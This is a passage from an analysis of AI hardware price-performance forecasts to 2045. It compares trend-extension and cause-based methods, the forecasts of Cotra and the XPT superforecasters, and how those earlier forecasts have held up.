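But the factors affect each other. Rapid density growth is hard to combine with cheap silicon, and slow growth weakens Nvidia's reason for charging a premium. One commenter on a 2023 forum post considered the extreme case by comparing chipmakers with the tyre company Goodyear, which had $20 billion in revenue and $17 billion in production costs, a gross margin of 15 per cent. If chip technology stopped improving and Nvidia's gross margin fell to that level, chip prices would fall about 3.4-fold at the same production cost.

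Demand for AI also pushes density and area per dollar in opposite directions. A boom funds research that raises density years later, but in the meantime it lets every supplier charge more, so a dollar buys less chip area. A slump lowers prices but cuts funding for the research that would raise density later.

Heat links transistor density and chip design, because transistors that run slowly or sit idle to keep the chip cool do fewer operations. A forecaster who combines rapid density growth with rapid design gains is therefore assuming that energy efficiency or cooling will improve to match.

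Some events would improve or worsen all three factors together. A war over Taiwan would raise prices and delay new nodes and designs, while AI that greatly sped up research might improve all three.

The next table shows how much these links matter if each factor follows a bell curve on a log scale, with an 80 per cent chance of falling between its slow and fast values.

| How the factors vary | 80 per cent range for the gain by 2045 |
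|---|---|
| Independently | 39x to 1,600x |
| Density and area per dollar in opposite directions (correlation −0.5) | 58x to 1,100x |
| Density and area per dollar together (correlation +0.5) | 28x to 2,200x |
| All three in perfect step | 10x to 6,000x |

The economic links suggest a range closer to the second row. The calculation treats the slow and fast values as equally far from the most likely one, but the slow values are closer to the recent evidence, so the table is a better guide to the width of the range than to its centre.

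### Extending the trend instead

Nesov does not think anyone can build a twenty-year forecast from known causes. He worries about labelling particular gains as "one-time", because much of Moore's law probably consists of such gains, with different people noticing different ones at different times. He thinks it was always hard to predict specifically what would keep progress going, even while progress continued. He therefore uses the long-run trend in price-performance as a starting point that a forecaster can adjust.

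*Slowdown After 2028* takes Epoch AI's trend of 1.39x a year in price-performance and checks it against whole data centres. An H100 system cost about $45,000 per chip, including buildings and networks, for 10^15 FLOP/s. A GB200 system cost about $55,000 per chip for 2.5 times the speed. Counting two years between the systems gives an improvement of 1.42x a year.

Computing history offers him some support. As *Transformative AI and Compute* points out, transistor counts tracked the speed of ordinary processors well until about 2005, but not afterward. AI then moved to GPUs, a change that Moore's law does not capture. Tensor cores, shorter number formats and a second die followed, all of which look like one-time gains. Someone who listed the known causes of improvement in 2005 would probably have missed most of these later ones.

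Nesov also thinks the trend should cover the full cost of a data centre, not just the chips. Advanced packaging may cut the cost of the equipment around the chips, so price-performance could keep improving even if chips stopped getting cheaper.

The weakness of the method is that it gives no rule for choosing the trend. Small differences between measurements become enormous over twenty years.

| Trend | Annual growth | Gain over 20 years |
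|---|---|---|
| 470 GPU models, 2006–2021 | 1.33x | 300x |
| Trend used by Nesov | 1.39x | 720x |
| Chips sold, 2023–2025 | 1.49x | 2,900x |
| The same, 90 per cent interval | 1.36x to 1.66x | 470x to 25,000x |

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) extends a chart by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that begins in 1900, before electronic computers, and argues that growth has been speeding up ever since. Its curve, fitted by eye, had a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023 and projected roughly a 1,000-fold gain by 2030, compared with about tenfold for an ordinary exponential trend.

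Price-performance has so far fallen well short of the curve. Even without any further acceleration, doubling every 0.93 years would have raised it almost eightfold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. The gain was about 2.5x in Epoch AI's sales data. A former chip designer had already objected in the comments that 100-fold gains in computing per dollar were taking longer. The gain that began in 1997 took six years, the next took nine and the latest took eleven. Those periods correspond to growth of 2.2x, 1.7x and 1.5x a year, so new causes of growth did replace old ones, but growth still slowed.

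The dispute between the two methods is about how much gain to expect from causes that nobody can name yet. Extending the slowest trend in the table gives a 300-fold gain by 2045, compared with 10-fold in the slow case. A forecaster who accepts both that trend and the slow case's inputs therefore expects unknown causes to multiply the gain by about 30. New kinds of hardware have produced gains of that size before, but TSMC's lead times mean that hardware requiring a new manufacturing process is unlikely to arrive before the early 2030s.

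### Checking the forecast from the supply side

Dean and Nesov also compared two ways of forecasting the total amount of AI computing power:

total computing power = chip area produced × FLOP/s per mm²

total computing power = dollars invested × FLOP/s per dollar

For 2028 to 2045, Dean's 1.3x for production and 1.2x for speed per area multiply to 1.56x a year. Nesov first assumed investment would stay flat after 2028, then revised this using the dot-com boom, when the largest projects cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the largest technology companies could spend about $80 billion a year, or three to four times as much.

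By analogy, he supposed that the leading AI companies of 2050 could spend three times $140 billion a year, and that a training system could absorb two years of that spending, or $840 billion. This sixfold rise in the cost of a training system is about 1.1x a year. Multiplying that by 1.4x gives growth of 1.54x a year, which brings forward the next 2,000-fold increase in training compute from 2050 to about 2045.

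Dean took the match between 1.56x and 1.54x as a sign that both forecasts were roughly plausible. This check is weaker than it looks. Dividing one equation by the other shows that, if the investor's share of world production stays the same, chip area per dollar must grow by 1.3 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 1.18x a year. Dividing price-performance by speed per area gives nearly the same figure, 1.4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.17x. At these rates, silicon per dollar would grow about 15-fold over seventeen years. At Dean's later estimate of 1.12x a year, it would grow only sevenfold.

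So the two totals agree only if silicon becomes much cheaper. If area per dollar stayed flat, investment growing 1.1x a year would pay for production to grow only 1.1x, and computing power would grow 1.32x a year. By 2045, it would have risen about 110-fold since 2028, compared with 1,700-fold at 1.55x a year.

Nesov also doubted that world chip production could be used to predict what one company could afford. He expects a painful slump in investment in the early 2030s, followed by a faster recovery from a lower level, rather than smooth growth. That would affect the path to 2045 more than it would affect the average rate. Margins might fall early in the slump, while the damage to research might not show up in chips until years later.

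### Cotra's forecast and the superforecasters

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a model of when AI might become transformative. She assumed that computing power per dollar would double every 2.5 years (1.32x a year) and level off by 2100 after a millionfold gain. At that rate, it would grow 256-fold in twenty years.

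She also listed causes that could produce about a 144-fold gain in twenty years. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises her list, and the table groups her causes to match Dean's.

| Source of the gain | Cotra, from 2020 | Dean, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 3x | 16x |
| Chip design | 6x | 5x |
| Costs, prices and longer use | 8x | 10x |
| Total | 144x | 840x |

Almost all of the difference comes from transistors. TSMC's density growth since 2020, 1.07x a year, would compound to 3.9x in twenty years, which is much closer to Cotra's figure. Her design factor includes gains from lower-precision numbers and faster communication, so it does not hold precision constant. Her economic factor consists of three doublings: one from spreading research costs over more years as progress slows, one from spreading a chip's purchase price in the same way, and one from economies of scale, specialisation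 and closer optimisation.

The second doubling raises the number of operations a chip performs over its life, not its speed per dollar of purchase price. A 2023 forecasting model by Epoch AI includes the same effect by assuming a chip's useful life in years is 1.2 ÷ (0.1 + annual growth in speed). Under that rule, buyers would keep chips for 2.4 years if price-performance grew at Dean's rate and for 5.4 years in the slow case. The longer use would therefore roughly double the operations that buyers in the slow case get from a chip of a given speed.

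Epoch AI's model assumed much larger gains from chip design than the evidence on today's chips supports. Its median assumption was that specialisation would make hardware 1.26 times as fast each year, up to a limit of 250-fold. Hardware would then become 100 times as fast between 2025 and 2045, compared with about 6 times in the middle case for design, even including gains from shorter number formats.

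Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, expected slower improvement than Cotra did. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them about computing prices in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), and 31 or 32 of them answered each relevant question. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar calculates that their median forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply that price-performance doubles every 4.1 years, which is growth of 1.18x a year, or 29-fold over twenty years. The equivalent of a 90 per cent interval for the doubling time runs from 2.6 to 7.5 years, which corresponds to growth of about 210-fold down to 6-fold over twenty years.

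Cotra and the superforecasters answered slightly different questions. Cotra included gains specific to machine learning, such as lower precision, while the superforecasters predicted the retail price of a unit of speed on a widely used processor. According to Hadshar, their main disagreement about the longer run was whether a new technology such as optical computing would make computation much cheaper.

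### How the older forecasts have done

The earliest dates in these forecasts have now passed. Cotra's 2020 report projected that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 operations in 2025, counting every operation a chip performs over its lifetime. In 2022 she raised this to 3.8 × 10^18. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was 7 × 10^17, with an upper end of 1.5 × 10^18.

As a rough check, a GB300 bought for $42,000 and run at 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak for three to four years would do 2.3 to 3.0 × 10^18 operations per dollar of its purchase price. Cotra's original figure was therefore about six or seven times too low, and her revised one was somewhat too high. The superforecasters made their forecast two years after her first report, but their median was still three or four times too low, and their upper end was also too low.

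Hadshar's 2023 comparison was less favorable to Cotra's revised figure because Epoch AI estimated at the time that the best GPUs already provided 4.2 × 10^18 operations per dollar. But Epoch AI's own forecasting model gave only 4 × 10^17 in the same year. The lower figure corresponds to about 2 × 10^13 operations per second over a three-year life, roughly the ordinary 32-bit speed of an A100. The choice of whether to count tensor cores can therefore change the score more than several years of real progress.

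Cotra attributed her tenfold revision to three corrections. She had used the V100 as her reference when the A100 offered two to three times the performance per dollar, she had used public rental prices when large companies paid a half to a third as much, and she had assumed that chips ran at a third of their peak when developers were reaching about half. Multiplied together, these corrections give a factor of 6 to 13.5. At her assumed growth rate, a tenfold error in the starting level equals about eight years of progress.

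According to one superforecaster team's summary, quoted by Hadshar, five of its eight forecasters relied on faulty data. Many used an outdated Wikipedia article and predicted future prices worse than those already available. These errors also make the superforecasters' growth rate suspect. If they were right about 2050 but the real level in 2025 was 3 × 10^18, price-performance would grow only 1.12x a year from now on, much like the slow case.

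Cotra's growth rate has proved much more accurate than her starting point. From the A100 in 2020 to the GB300 in 2025, bit-operations per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.32 a year, before adjusting for inflation, almost exactly the rate she assumed. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a review of her whole model, also found that her estimates of hardware prices and spending were close. Her large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which improved about 200 per cent a year instead of the 30 per cent she had assumed.

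That success covers only a quarter of a twenty-year forecast. Cotra called her hardware forecasts the most likely of her estimates "to be knowably mistaken" and thought them solid only until about 2040. The review also quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who built one of Epoch AI's GPU models. He criticized Cotra for treating the halving time of computing prices as a single fixed number, which he thought made her model overconfident. The same criticism applies to any forecast that extends one growth rate to 2045.

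### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Recent forecasts mostly stop around 2030. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* (2025) forecasts that computing, investment, data, hardware and energy will keep growing exponentially until then. It names changes in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons growth might depart from this trend.

In April 2025, before his long-range forecast, Dean estimated that the total cost of owning one H100's worth of computing power would fall from $50,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025 and $15,000 in 2027. Computing power per dollar would therefore grow 3.3x in four years, or 1.35x a year. The halving by 2025 is broadly consistent with Epoch AI's sales data, although those cover only the chips.

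A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected unusually fast gains before 2030. He thought that high research spending would pay off and that Nvidia's margins would mostly disappear, cutting the cost of its data centres by 30 to 60 per cent. The research spending may still pay off, but the fall in margins had not started by late 2026, when Nvidia's gross margin was still about 75 per cent.

Growth in supply appears to be slowing sooner than growth in price-performance. Dean expected a shortage of wafers to reduce growth in AI chip production from 1.65x a year to about 1.25x after 2027. The *Compute Forecast* for the scenario Europe 2031 (2026) also projects a slowdown, mainly because there are too few EUV scanners. In its projection, growth in the world's AI computing capacity, measured in gigawatts of power, falls from about 2.2x a year to 1.25x by 2031. More efficient chips would add computing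 power beyond this growth in gigawatts. If scanners stay scarce, suppliers will have little reason to cut prices, and the fall in margins that Dean expects will not come until the 2030s.

### What "no AGI by 2045" assumes

Dean's forecast applies only if nobody has built AGI by 2045. Nesov analyses a similar scenario, in which AI brings no transformative change before then, but says he does not particularly expect it. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says AGI forecasts usually range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. If those forecasts are right, AGI will probably exist by 2045, and there may never be a fair test of Dean's 1.4x figure.

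Assuming no AGI also affects the inputs. Without AGI, AI has probably earned less than investors hoped, so lower margins and smaller research budgets are both plausible. It would be inconsistent to assume that margins fall for this reason while research funding stays at boom levels.

Chip design would respond to AI-driven research first, because designers can work in software and a new chip takes about 18 months. Even so, Dean's scenario for 2027, in which AI automates much of AI research, raises average chip efficiency only from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of the H100. He expected companies to direct most automated research elsewhere, and most of the gain to come from specialised inference chips. In the long run, faster design raises growth only if it leads to new kinds of hardware.

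Density would take longer to improve. AI might raise research effort on transistors tenfold in 2030 and keep it there. In the model of Bloom and colleagues, density would then rise 4.6-fold by 2045 if progress gets harder as fast as recent budgets suggest, compared with 1.7-fold without the extra effort. If progress gets harder at their slower long-run rate, density would rise about 250-fold with the extra effort, far above Veedrac's higher ceiling. The model leaves out the time needed to build factories and run experiments on real wafers. AI could shorten the five to seven years TSMC spends on each node by replacing some tests with simulations, but TSMC would still need new machines.

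The chip area a dollar buys could shrink at first. If a chip could do the work of a skilled employee, buyers would pay far more for it than they do now, and suppliers could not expand quickly enough to meet demand. Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers could then raise their prices even while AI was making the chips better. Automated factories and cheaper construction could reverse this once supply caught up.
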